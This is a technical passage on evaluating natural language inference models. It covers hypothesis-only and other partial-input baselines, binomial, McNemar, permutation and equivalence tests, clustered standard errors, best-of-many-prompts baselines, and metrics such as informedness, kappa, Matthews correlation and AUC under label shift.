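A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier scores at chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a modified version of SNLI. They made three copies of each item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. Because every hypothesis then appears equally often with each label, a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, while a model that also receives the premise can score 100% by copying it.

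A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues also hid the label in a combination of code words, one in each text. A version with two labels needs only four code words, with A or C in the premise and B or D in the hypothesis. A with B or C with D means "entailment", and A with D or C with B means "not entailment". If each combination is used equally often, each code word occurs equally often with both labels, so neither text alone reveals the label.

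A bigram baseline can't solve this puzzle either unless it includes cross-text pairs, which make the task trivial. Without them, its total for A with B plus its total for C with D must equal its total for A with D plus its total for C with B, because both sums contain the same four weights and the same starting values. It therefore can't score the entailed combinations above zero and the others below zero.

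Real data also contains patterns that a hypothesis-only baseline misses. When Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the last noun of each SNLI premise along with the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. The noun may be of some use to a person, though they treat it as useless. In one of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and the mention of a train is at least weak evidence about toys.

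The objection holds even if some of those gains are legitimate. A failed baseline rules out only the clues that this classifier could have learned from this part of the input and this training data. Trying several baselines rules out more clues, and cross-text pairs are especially useful because they cover some patterns that no partial input contains. A successful baseline is much more informative because it proves that a shortcut exists.

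Some dataset papers still conclude too much from a hypothesis-only model's low score. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a three-label test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, compares them with a random baseline of 33.3%, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, and if they were prompted without training on SEA-NLI items, they could not have learned clues specific to the dataset. The comparison with 33.3% is also doubtful. F1 combines precision and recall for each label, and if the scores are averages over the three labels, a constant guesser would get only 16.7% on a balanced test. A model that nearly always answered "neutral", a sensible reply when there is no premise, could easily score between 20% and 30%.

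Wang and colleagues make a related mistake with the small diagnostic set that accompanies their benchmark. They trained fastText on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI, obtained 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, and concluded that the set doesn't suffer from such artifacts. The scores show only that clues from SNLI and MultiNLI don't work there. The diagnostic set could have its own clues, which only a classifier trained on part of it would find.

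### Whether the tested model uses the same clues

A high partial-input score leaves open whether the tested model uses the premise. The score comes from a separate classifier that never received the premise, and the tested model may have learned something better from the same data.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on 600 edited items. Half came from a two-way task in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis either more or less likely. They picked items that a shallow classifier had answered correctly, kept the sentence containing the clue, and rewrote other text so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa, trained on the complete items, answered 75% to 76% of the edited two-way items correctly. A fastText classifier, also given the complete text, scored 24.3%. Random guessing would score about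 50%, so fastText was still following the old clues, which now led to the wrong label. Selecting items this way makes the drop larger than it would be on a random sample, but RoBERTa clearly used more than those clues.

Elazar and colleagues replaced each premise with one from an unrelated item and measured how often a model changed its answer from "entailment". On RTE, models trained on the task changed it 97% to 100% of the time, even though the hypotheses alone contain usable clues to the answer. On MultiNLI, where the original answer could also be "contradiction", the range was 47% to 82%. But Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying only on word overlap would also pass this test, because an unrelated premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

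The baseline can also split the test set into items it gets right and items it gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set this way and tested three strong models of the time. The best model scored 86.5% on the whole test, 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and 72.7% on the rest. Part of that gap may be because clearly worded items are easier for any reader. The 72.7% is still better evidence of competence than the overall score, because it comes from items where clues in the hypothesis fail.

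### Shallow baselines under distribution shift

The recipe scores the baseline on both test sets because a clue that works on one may fail on the other. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other datasets. They also report three shallow baselines: the majority class, fastText on hypotheses alone, and a random forest (a set of decision trees) that uses 19 measures of similarity between the two texts.

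| | SNLI | Average of 14 other datasets | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 32.8% | 47.1% | +14.3 |
| Hypothesis only | 66.9% | 45.8% | −21.1 |
| Random forest | 54.0% | 53.2% | −0.8 |
| LSTM (a simple neural network) | 72.7% | 49.0% | −23.7 |
| BERT | 90.6% | 62.2% | −28.4 |

The majority-class baseline gains 14 points because many of the other datasets have two labels or one very common label, and because Zhang and colleagues chose the majority label separately for each dataset. BERT loses more points than hypothesis-only fastText, though their relative drops are almost identical, at 31.3% and 31.5%. But BERT still finishes 15 points above the majority-class baseline, while fastText finishes one point below it, so the clues fastText learned from SNLI are mostly useless elsewhere.

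Results differ widely between the two-way tests, which the averages do not show. Zhang and colleagues scored three-label models on most of these tests by adding the scores for "neutral" and "contradiction".

| Two-way test | Majority class | Hypothesis only | Random forest | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 49.3% | 49.1% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| SciTail | 62.9% | 56.0% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| DPR | 48.4% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
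| WNLI | 48.7% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 51.9% |
| FN+ | 56.6% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| ADD-1 | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| SPR | 65.2% | 53.0% | 64.4% | 59.6% |

RTE is the only dataset on which BERT has a large lead over every baseline. On SciTail, the random forest beats BERT by six points. On ADD-1, all four scores, including BERT's 83.7%, lie within 0.6 points of each other.

A baseline that uses the right clue can also predict how a stronger model will fail. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a shallow classifier mainly on word overlap and tested it on MultiNLI and on HANS, a two-way test in which high overlap often does not mean entailment. It scored 65.4% on MultiNLI, 19 points below BERT. On all three parts of HANS, its F1 was 66.7% for "entailment" and zero for "not entailment", the same as always guessing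 "entailment" when the labels are balanced. BERT did little better on the part with reordered words, where its F1 scores were 67.2% and 7.8%. A hypothesis-only classifier did not predict this failure, as its F1 scores on the same items were 52.6% and 44.4%, close to those from guessing by coin flip.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a three-label dataset that people wrote over three rounds to fool current models. In the third round, a model trained on all the available data scored 44.4%, and the same model trained on hypotheses alone scored 42.8%. The expected score from guessing is 33%. Only 1.6 points of the full model's score are evidence that it used the premise, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to that model because the writers were trying to fool models of its type.

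The same reasoning applies to robustness results. Suppose a model scores 74% on a clean test and 67% on a shifted one, while a bigram baseline scores 73% and 66%. The model loses only seven points and stays well above 50% on both sets, but so does the baseline, so these scores are not evidence that the model does more than the baseline. The model may still answer different items correctly, which can be checked by splitting both sets by whether the baseline was right.

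### Clues in model-written data

Language models now write many test items, and their text can contain stronger clues to the label than text by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and had them write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. BERT trained on the hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96% on the three model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

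Repetition explains much of this. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times across about 134,000 training items, and 92% of its uses of "swimming" are in contradictions. A simple classifier with ten words as features exceeded 60% on each model-written dataset but barely beat the majority class on SNLI. The three models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately did not filter the output, so newer or more carefully checked data may well be better. On WANLI, where people revised model-written text, Elazar and colleagues' hypothesis-only models beat the majority class by only 7.4 points.

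The clues in human-written hypotheses also helped classify model-written ones. BERT trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the hypotheses written by GPT-4, so its accuracy rose 16 points under a distribution shift even though it had never received a premise. Anyone who uses a language model to write a shifted test set should therefore check it with two hypothesis-only classifiers, one trained on the original data and the other on part of the new set.

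## Testing whether a score differs from guessing

A model that scores 54% on a balanced two-way test is four points above chance, but a random guesser will sometimes score 54% too. How often this happens depends on the number of items. If a guesser has a 50% chance of being right on each of *n* items, the standard deviation of its accuracy (the standard error) is 0.5/√*n*, and about 95% of its scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50%.

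| Items | Standard error | 95% range around 50% | Correct answers needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,463 | 0.7 points | 48.7% to 51.3% | 2,805 (51.3%) |
| 277 | 3.0 points | 44.1% to 55.9% | 156 (56.3%) |
| 148 | 4.1 points | 41.9% to 58.1% | 87 (58.8%) |
| 81 | 5.6 points | 39.1% to 60.9% | 50 (61.7%) |

The first two sizes are from the QNLI and RTE development sets, and the other two are from small adversarial versions of the same tests. On QNLI, the range is only 1.3 points either side of 50%, so random guessing would almost never score 54%. On RTE, the range is about 6 points either side, so a score of 54% from guessing would not be unusual. The range widens to about 8 points either side with 148 items and about 11 with 81. With 81 items, even 60% could be luck.

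### The binomial test by hand

The last column of the table comes from the exact binomial test, which can be done by hand for 20 items. Suppose a model gets 15 of them right. Guessing each answer by coin toss gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 15,504 have exactly 15 correct answers, 4,845 have 16, 1,140 have 17, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has 20. In total, 21,700 outcomes, or 2.07%, have at least 15 correct answers.

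Getting 5 or fewer right is equally unlikely, so a coin guesser has a 4.1% chance of scoring at least as far from 50% as this model did. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. With 14 correct answers, the p-value would be 11.5%. Both directions count because models can also score well below chance, as several did on WNLI's development set. The p-value is calculated for a coin guesser, so it is not the chance that this model is guessing.

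### Constant guessers and answer rates

The binomial test is suited to comparing a model with random guessing by coin flip. Comparing the model with a guesser that always gives the same answer requires a different test, because that guesser's score on a given set is fixed. Always answering "entailment" gets 146 of RTE's 277 development items right, and the test has to determine whether the model does better on the same items.

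McNemar's test compares two classifiers scored on the same items, using only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the standard test for this comparison. If the two classifiers were equally accurate in general, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one, so the binomial test applies to them. When a model is compared with a guesser that always answers "entailment", these are the items on which the model answers "not entailment", so the test checks whether those answers are right more often than wrong.

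Suppose the model answers "not entailment" on 40 RTE items and is right on 27. Compared with a guesser that always answers "entailment", it gets 27 more items right and 13 more wrong, which gives it 160 correct answers, or 57.8%. A fair coin would split 40 items at least as unevenly as 27 to 13 only 3.8% of the time, so the lead is significant at the 5% level. A binomial test of 57.8% against a fixed 52.7% would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant, because it counts chance variation on all 277 items, even though the model and the constant guesser give the same answer on 237 of them.

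A model can fail this test and still use the text. The earlier example of a model with 63% accuracy on 1,000 items, 650 of them entailed, shows how. It answers "not entailment" 500 times and is right 240 times, so McNemar's test finds no advantage over always answering "entailment". A permutation test compares the model with its own-rate baseline instead:

1. Keep the model's answers as they are and shuffle the correct labels among the items.
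2. Calculate the accuracy of the answers against the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
4. Add one to that count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

Shuffling breaks any link between the answers and the items but preserves the label balance and the model's answer rates. In the example, the shuffled scores centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the actual score of 63% is more than eight standard deviations away. For a constant guesser, every shuffle gives the same accuracy, so the p-value is 1. Fisher's exact test, available in most statistics software, calculates the same probability from the confusion table without shuffling.

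A second kind of permutation test retrains the classifier each time the labels are shuffled. According to *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016), retraining tests whether any classifier can learn to beat chance from the data, while keeping the classifier fixed tests only that classifier. The fixed-classifier test is therefore the one to use for evaluating a finished model.

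None of these tests can show how a model beats chance. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) takes a p-value below 0.05 to mean that a classifier "has truly classified", which is reasonable if the only alternative is luck. But a bigram baseline that picks up word clues would pass the same test.

### Items that share a passage

The tests so far assume that items are independent, but in QNLI many items share a paragraph and some share a question. This doesn't matter for a guesser that chooses each answer independently at random. However, the guesser described earlier that compares a question's two sentences gets both items right or both wrong. If all of QNLI's development items came in such pairs, 95% of this guesser's scores would fall within 1.9 points of 50%, instead of 1.3, and the binomial test would too often classify its score as different from guessing.

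The general formula comes from survey sampling. If each source supplies *m* items and the results on two items from the same source have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The guesser that gets pairs right or wrong together has *m* = 2 and *ρ* = 1, so its variance doubles. With ten items per paragraph, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a factor of 1.9, so 5,463 items give the same precision as about 2,900 independent ones.

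The effect of shared sources varies greatly between tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for them. The correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has only a few per passage. Miller lists SQuAD, the source of QNLI, among the tests that need this correction.

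Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 mathematics questions generated from templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every question came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores shared templates, was about equally wide in both cases. It should contain the true score 95% of the time, but with ten templates it did so only 51% of the time.

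Miller's correction is the clustered standard error. For every pair of items from the same source, it multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score. It then adds up these products, counting each pair twice, and divides the sum by *n*². Adding the result to the ordinary squared standard error and taking the square root gives the clustered standard error. An alternative is to resample whole paragraphs instead of single items. Both methods need a reasonable number of sources, which QNLI has. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from resampling whole sources contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software repositories. A permutation test on QNLI accounts for the paired guesser if it shuffles labels only among items that share a question.

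### Differences between training runs

A significant score is evidence about one trained model, and training the same model again can give a very different score. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) describes large differences in accuracy between runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. These choices include the classifier's starting weights, the order of the training items, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports the minimum, mean and maximum accuracy on RTE when these choices vary, along with the result of every run.

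Individual runs matter because some may be guessing. If three runs score 70% on RTE and two score 52.7%, the average of 63% does not represent any of them. It is more sensible to report that training worked in three runs and that the other two appear to have produced models that always predict the same label.

The spread between runs can't replace the standard error over items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation due to which questions the test contains. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has no variation of the first kind. But if it is right on half of all true/false questions, its score on a random 100 of them still has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

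Pooling the runs is also a mistake. Five runs on 277 items produce 1,385 answers, and treating these as independent would reduce the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.3, even though the test contains no new items. Miller recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Error bars often seem to leave out part of the variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

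### Showing that a model is at chance

A model that gets 44 of 81 items right scores 54.3%, with a p-value of about 0.5. This score is not significantly different from chance, but that doesn't show the model was guessing. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the result, runs from 43.5% to 64.7%. A model that solves a quarter of the items and guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of 62.5%, which is inside that range.

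These limits come from the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either this or a simple Bayesian interval for small tests. The usual method, which Miller recommends, takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, such intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Resampling the items did not solve the problem.

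The choice of method hardly matters for scores near 50%, since the usual method gives 43.5% to 65.2% for the same 44 correct answers. It matters for strong models. With 79 of 81 correct, the usual interval runs from 94.2% to an impossible 100.9%, while Wilson's runs from 91.4% to 99.3%. Wilson's method or the Bayesian one is therefore better for comparing a strong model's clean and shifted accuracy on a small test.

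An evaluator needs an equivalence test to support the claim that a model is at chance. The evaluator first chooses a margin, say 2 points, within which a difference from 50% would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true accuracy is above 48% and whether it is below 52%, and both must be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. A score of 50.6% on QNLI's development set passes, with an interval of 49.5% to 51.7%. On RTE's development set, a model with 138 of 277 right is as close to 50% as possible, but it fails because its interval of 44.9% to 54.8% extends well past both limits.

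The margin has to be set before the results are known, because almost any result passes with a wide enough one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *TextSeal* (2026) does better in its study of whether people prefer text with or without a hidden watermark. A binomial test against 50% gave a p-value of 0.54. Rather than treat this as proof of no preference, the study also ran an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

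*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) uses an equivalence test to check whether performance is close to chance. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. The AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher rating to a real alteration than to a sham one, with ties counting half, was 0.5007. The test put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. This bound is much tighter than 11,216 coin tosses would allow, since their standard error is about half a point. It is probably so tight because the models nearly always gave the same answer whether or not anything had changed.

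Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, yet its stated confidence distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. So even a well-supported claim that a model is at chance applies only to the answers tested.

### How many items a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. To have 80% power to distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items must be about

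((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783

The first term accounts for random variation in the score of a coin-flip guesser, and the second for random variation in the model's score. The exact binomial test is slightly stricter, so 800 items is a better target.

Equivalence tests need more data. Singh's formula, adapted to a comparison with a coin, is *n* = ((1.645 + 0.84) × 0.5/*m*)², where *m* is the margin as a fraction. This gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, but equivalence requires passing both, which a true coin guesser would do only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the chance of passing both to 80%. A margin of 2 points then requires about 5,350 items, just under the size of QNLI's development set.

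| Items | Chance of detecting a true 55% | True accuracy detected 80% of the time | Margin at which a coin guesser passes an equivalence test 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,463 | over 99% | 52% | 2 points |
| 277 | 35% | 59% | 9 points |
| 148 | 20% | 62% | 12 points |
| 81 | 13% | 66% | 16 points |

With 81 items, a non-significant result does little to distinguish a model whose true accuracy is 55% from one that is guessing. A significant result would exaggerate the model's lead over chance. Significance requires a score of at least 61.7%, so the lead would appear to be at least 11.7 points when it is really 5. Card and colleagues warn about this exaggeration in small experiments. They also advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed score, since this only restates the p-value.

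They are mainly concerned with comparisons between models. They estimated the smallest improvement over the best system of May 2020 that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% power. It was 0.55 points on QNLI, 1.2 on RTE and 5.3 on WNLI. Papers claiming a new best result on WNLI reported an average gain of only 1.7 points. They estimated that 46% of the 57 claimed improvements across the benchmark came from comparisons with adequate power.

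These thresholds apply to accurate models that agree on most items. Two models that guess at random disagree on about half the items, so the gap between near-chance models varies much more than the gap between accurate ones. On QNLI's 5,463 items, a true difference between near-chance models would have to be about 2.7 points to be detected, compared with 0.55 for accurate models. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore a minimum for this purpose.

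### The best of many prompts

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the best score. If they try ten prompts, the fair comparison is with the best of ten coin-flip guessers, because each additional try is another chance to score well by luck. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate the expected score of that best guesser.

Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* of *n* items right. If *t* guessers are independent, the probability that all of them get at most *k* right is *F*(*k*)ᵗ. The best one gets exactly *k* right if all get at most *k* but not all get at most *k* − 1, which has probability *F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ. Multiplying this by *k*, adding up over all values of *k* and dividing by *n* gives the expected best accuracy:

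(1/*n*) Σ *k* [*F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ]

The best of ten tries at guessing on 100 two-way items has an expected score of 57.5%. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 tries to expect the same score. As a rule of thumb, the best of ten guessers scores about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and the best of 200 scores about 2.7 standard errors above it. On an 81-item test, the best of 200 would score roughly 65%.

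This baseline is an average, and the best of ten guessers will often exceed it. The test for a score of *k* correct answers uses the probability that the best of *t* guessers does at least as well, which is 1 − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ. A single guesser gets 60 or more of 100 items right 2.8% of the time, but the best of ten does so 25% of the time. With ten guessers, the probability first falls below 5% at 64 correct answers.

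Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 16 multiple-choice tasks. The prompts contained one, two or four worked examples, which makes 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. For each combination they tried up to 200 prompts with different examples and kept the best score. This score beat the ordinary guessing level in 255 cases. In 56 of those cases (22%), it did not beat the stricter baseline, which is the score expected from the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Without compression, there were 40 such cases.

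Five of the 16 tasks account for 51 of the 56 cases, and eight tasks had none. The models are old and the tasks were hard for them. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed other researchers' published results, only 3% to 10% of the scores above the ordinary chance level did not beat the stricter baseline.

They also checked whether passing the stricter baseline predicts success on new items. They chose the best prompt on 75% of each task's items and tested it on the rest, where it beat chance 73% of the time. Prompts that had passed the stricter baseline beat chance on the new items 92% of the time, compared with 81% for those that had passed the ordinary one. But 21% of the prompts that beat chance on the new items had failed the stricter baseline, while only 2% had failed the ordinary one. Overall, the stricter baseline's predictions were slightly less accurate, at 79% against 82%. It is the better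 choice if wrongly predicting success is worse than missing a prompt that would succeed.

The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, which is rarely true of prompts given to one model. If 200 prompts all make the model answer "entailment" every time, they all get the same score, so choosing the best one doesn't raise the result. In such cases the baseline is too strict. Yauney and Mimno acknowledge that dependence between classifiers makes a rigorous test difficult and leave that problem to later work.

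The formula also assumes that each guess is a fair coin flip, which can set the baseline too low. Suppose 65% of 1,000 items are entailed and one of ten prompts makes the model always answer "entailment". That prompt scores 65%, while the formula gives an expected score of only about 52% for the best of ten guessers.

A permutation test can handle both problems. The evaluator saves the answers from every prompt, shuffles the correct labels, scores all the prompts against the same shuffled labels and records the best score. The evaluator then repeats the shuffling and scoring several thousand times, without rerunning the model. Shuffling the labels leaves the answers unchanged, so prompts that give similar answers still do, and a prompt that always gives the same answer still scores 65%. The p-value comes from how often the best shuffled score matches or beats the best real one. If enough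 items are available, a simpler option is to choose the prompt on one set and run an ordinary binomial test on a separate set.

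## When the mix of labels changes between test sets

A model's accuracy can change between two test sets even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a guesser answers "entailment" 70% of the time, whatever the texts contain. Its expected accuracy is 50% on a balanced test set, 62% if 80% of the items are entailed, and 38% if only 20% are. Compared with its score on the balanced set, it seems to improve on the second set and fail on the third.

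This change is called label shift. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) define it in *MANDOLINE* as a shift in which the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In an entailment test, this means that the share of entailed items changes, but both the entailed and the non-entailed items are of the same kind and difficulty as before.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

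A model has a separate accuracy on each label. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of entailed items that it labels "entailment", and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of the other items that it labels "not entailment". If *p* is the share of entailed items, then

accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × TNR

Apart from sampling error, a pure label shift changes only the weights. Accuracy therefore rises with the share of entailed items if the TPR is higher than the TNR, falls if it is lower, and stays the same if the two are equal, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out. The guesser above has a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 30%, so its accuracy rises by 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of entailed items.

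Most real shifts change the rates too, and the two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% on a balanced clean test, which gives 75% accuracy. On a shifted test with 80% entailed items, its rates fall to 88% and 50%, but its accuracy rises to 80.4%. Applying the clean rates to the new mix gives 84%, so the change in mix added 9 points and the model's worse performance took away 3.6.

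### Scores that allow for the label mix

Balanced accuracy gives both labels equal weight, however common they are:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR)/2

A guesser answers "entailment" equally often on both kinds of item, so its TPR and TNR add up to 1 and its expected balanced accuracy is always 50%. Informedness, also known as Youden's index, puts the same information on a different scale:

informedness = TPR + TNR − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

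It is 0 for any guesser, 1 for a perfect model and −1 for a model that is always wrong. On a balanced test, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

Cohen's kappa measures how far a model has got from its own-rate baseline, *e*, towards a perfect score:

kappa = (accuracy − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the correct labels and the model's answers, with "entailment" coded as 1 and "not entailment" as 0. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts in the confusion table, it is

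(TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

This table applies all of these, plus F1 for "entailment", to a model that is right on 80% of entailed items and 40% of the others.

| | 50% entailed | 80% entailed | 20% entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% | 48% |
| Share of the more common label | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Own-rate baseline | 50% | 65.6% | 41.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
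| Informedness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| F1 for "entailment" | 67% | 82% | 38% |

Accuracy varies by 24 points and F1 by 44, although the model behaves the same way throughout. F1 is particularly misleading here because it ignores true negatives. A guesser that always answers "entailment" would have F1 scores of 67%, 89% and 33%, matching the model on the balanced set and beating it on the set with 80% entailed items.

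Informedness, kappa and the Matthews correlation all rescale the model's lead over its own-rate baseline. That lead equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) times informedness, so it shrinks when one label is rare, from 10 points on the balanced set to 6.4 on the other two. Kappa is the lead divided by the difference between perfect accuracy and the baseline. The Matthews correlation is informedness multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))), where *q* is the share of items that the model labels "entailment". If *q* equals *p*, all three scores are the same, so *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) calls the choice between them "academic" in that case.

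Informedness also equals the share of items a model solves, if the model solves the same share *k* of the items with each label and answers "entailment" at a fixed rate on the rest. A higher rate raises the TPR and lowers the TNR by the same amount, so informedness stays at *k*. The model in the table behaves like one that solves 20% of the items and answers "entailment" on three quarters of the others. The two models described earlier that know half the items, one tossing a coin on the rest and the other always answering "entailment", both have an informedness of 0.5.

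### Area under the ROC curve

Many models give each item a probability of entailment, and the evaluator turns it into a label by comparing it with a threshold, usually 0.5. The ROC curve shows the TPR against the false-positive rate (1 − TNR) at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen entailed item has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one, with ties counting half:

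AUC = (wins + ½ × ties)/(number of entailed items × number of other items)

For example, suppose a model gives three entailed items probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three non-entailed items 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. All six are above 0.5, so the model labels every item "entailment". Its accuracy is 50% and its informedness is 0. But the entailed item has the higher probability in eight of the nine entailed/non-entailed pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.68, the model would get five of the six items right.

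AUC is useful for finding ability that a badly placed threshold hides. It doesn't change under pure label shift, because it is calculated from pairs of items with different labels and doesn't depend on how many items have each label. If a model returns only labels, any pair to which it gives the same answer counts as a tie, and the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

### The dispute over which score to prefer

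The choice of summary score hardly matters on balanced tests. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* calculates the scores for 9,261 combinations of label balance, TPR and TNR. For the 231 balanced combinations that do at least as well as an uninformative model, accuracy has a correlation of at least 0.99 with balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation. Across all the combinations, including very unbalanced ones, its correlations with the other summary scores are only 0.81 to 0.86.

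*Evaluation* (2020), by David Powers, argues for informedness because it measures how likely a decision is to be informed by the item rather than made by chance. Powers objects to kappa because the share of each answer still influences it, and he sees no situation where kappa would be a better measure of agreement than correlation. The table above supports the first objection, since kappa nearly halves between the balanced set and the one with 20% entailed items.

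The case for the Matthews correlation is that a good score should also reflect how far a user can trust each answer. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the example of a model with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90%. When half the items are positive, 88.9% of the model's positive answers are correct. When one item in a thousand is positive, only 0.8% are. Informedness is 0.70 in both cases, while the Matthews correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.07.

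The Matthews correlation falls because it is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) explains. Markedness is the share of positive answers that are correct, plus the share of negative answers that are correct, minus 1. The correlation is high only when both informedness and markedness are high. Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, whom Baygin and colleagues cite, prefer it to accuracy and F1 for two-way tests. In a 2021 paper with Niklas Tötsch, they also rank it above balanced accuracy and informedness.

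The drop from 0.70 to 0.07 matters to someone who has to act on the model's answers, but it comes entirely from the test set. Someone comparing clean and shifted results wants to know whether the model has changed, and the Matthews correlation would wrongly suggest that it had become much worse. Informedness is therefore the better choice for measuring robustness. Powers accepts the Matthews correlation for comparisons in which neither set of labels is the standard, such as agreement between two annotators, but an entailment test has a standard.

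*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for AUC. In its results, the TPR fell and the TNR rose as positive items became rarer, so informedness and balanced accuracy changed too. This is consistent with their formulas, which give constant values only if both rates stay constant. The finding is a warning to developers who retrain a model or move its threshold for each dataset. But AUC ignores the labels a model actually gives, so a model that went from good answers to answering "entailment" every time could keep the same AUC.

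Informedness has practical weaknesses too. Half of it depends on the rarer label, so it is less precise on unbalanced sets. Its standard error is

√(TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + TNR(1 − TNR)/*n*₀)

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of entailed and non-entailed items. For the model in the table, this is 0.028 with 500 items of each kind, 0.037 with 800 entailed and 200 others, and 0.155 with 990 and 10. In the last case, a single non-entailed item changes informedness by 0.1.

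For a constant guesser, one of the totals in the Matthews correlation's denominator is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which Baygin and colleagues list as undefined. Some software returns 0 instead. Informedness is 0 for such a guesser without any special rule, provided the test contains both labels.

### When plain accuracy is the right score

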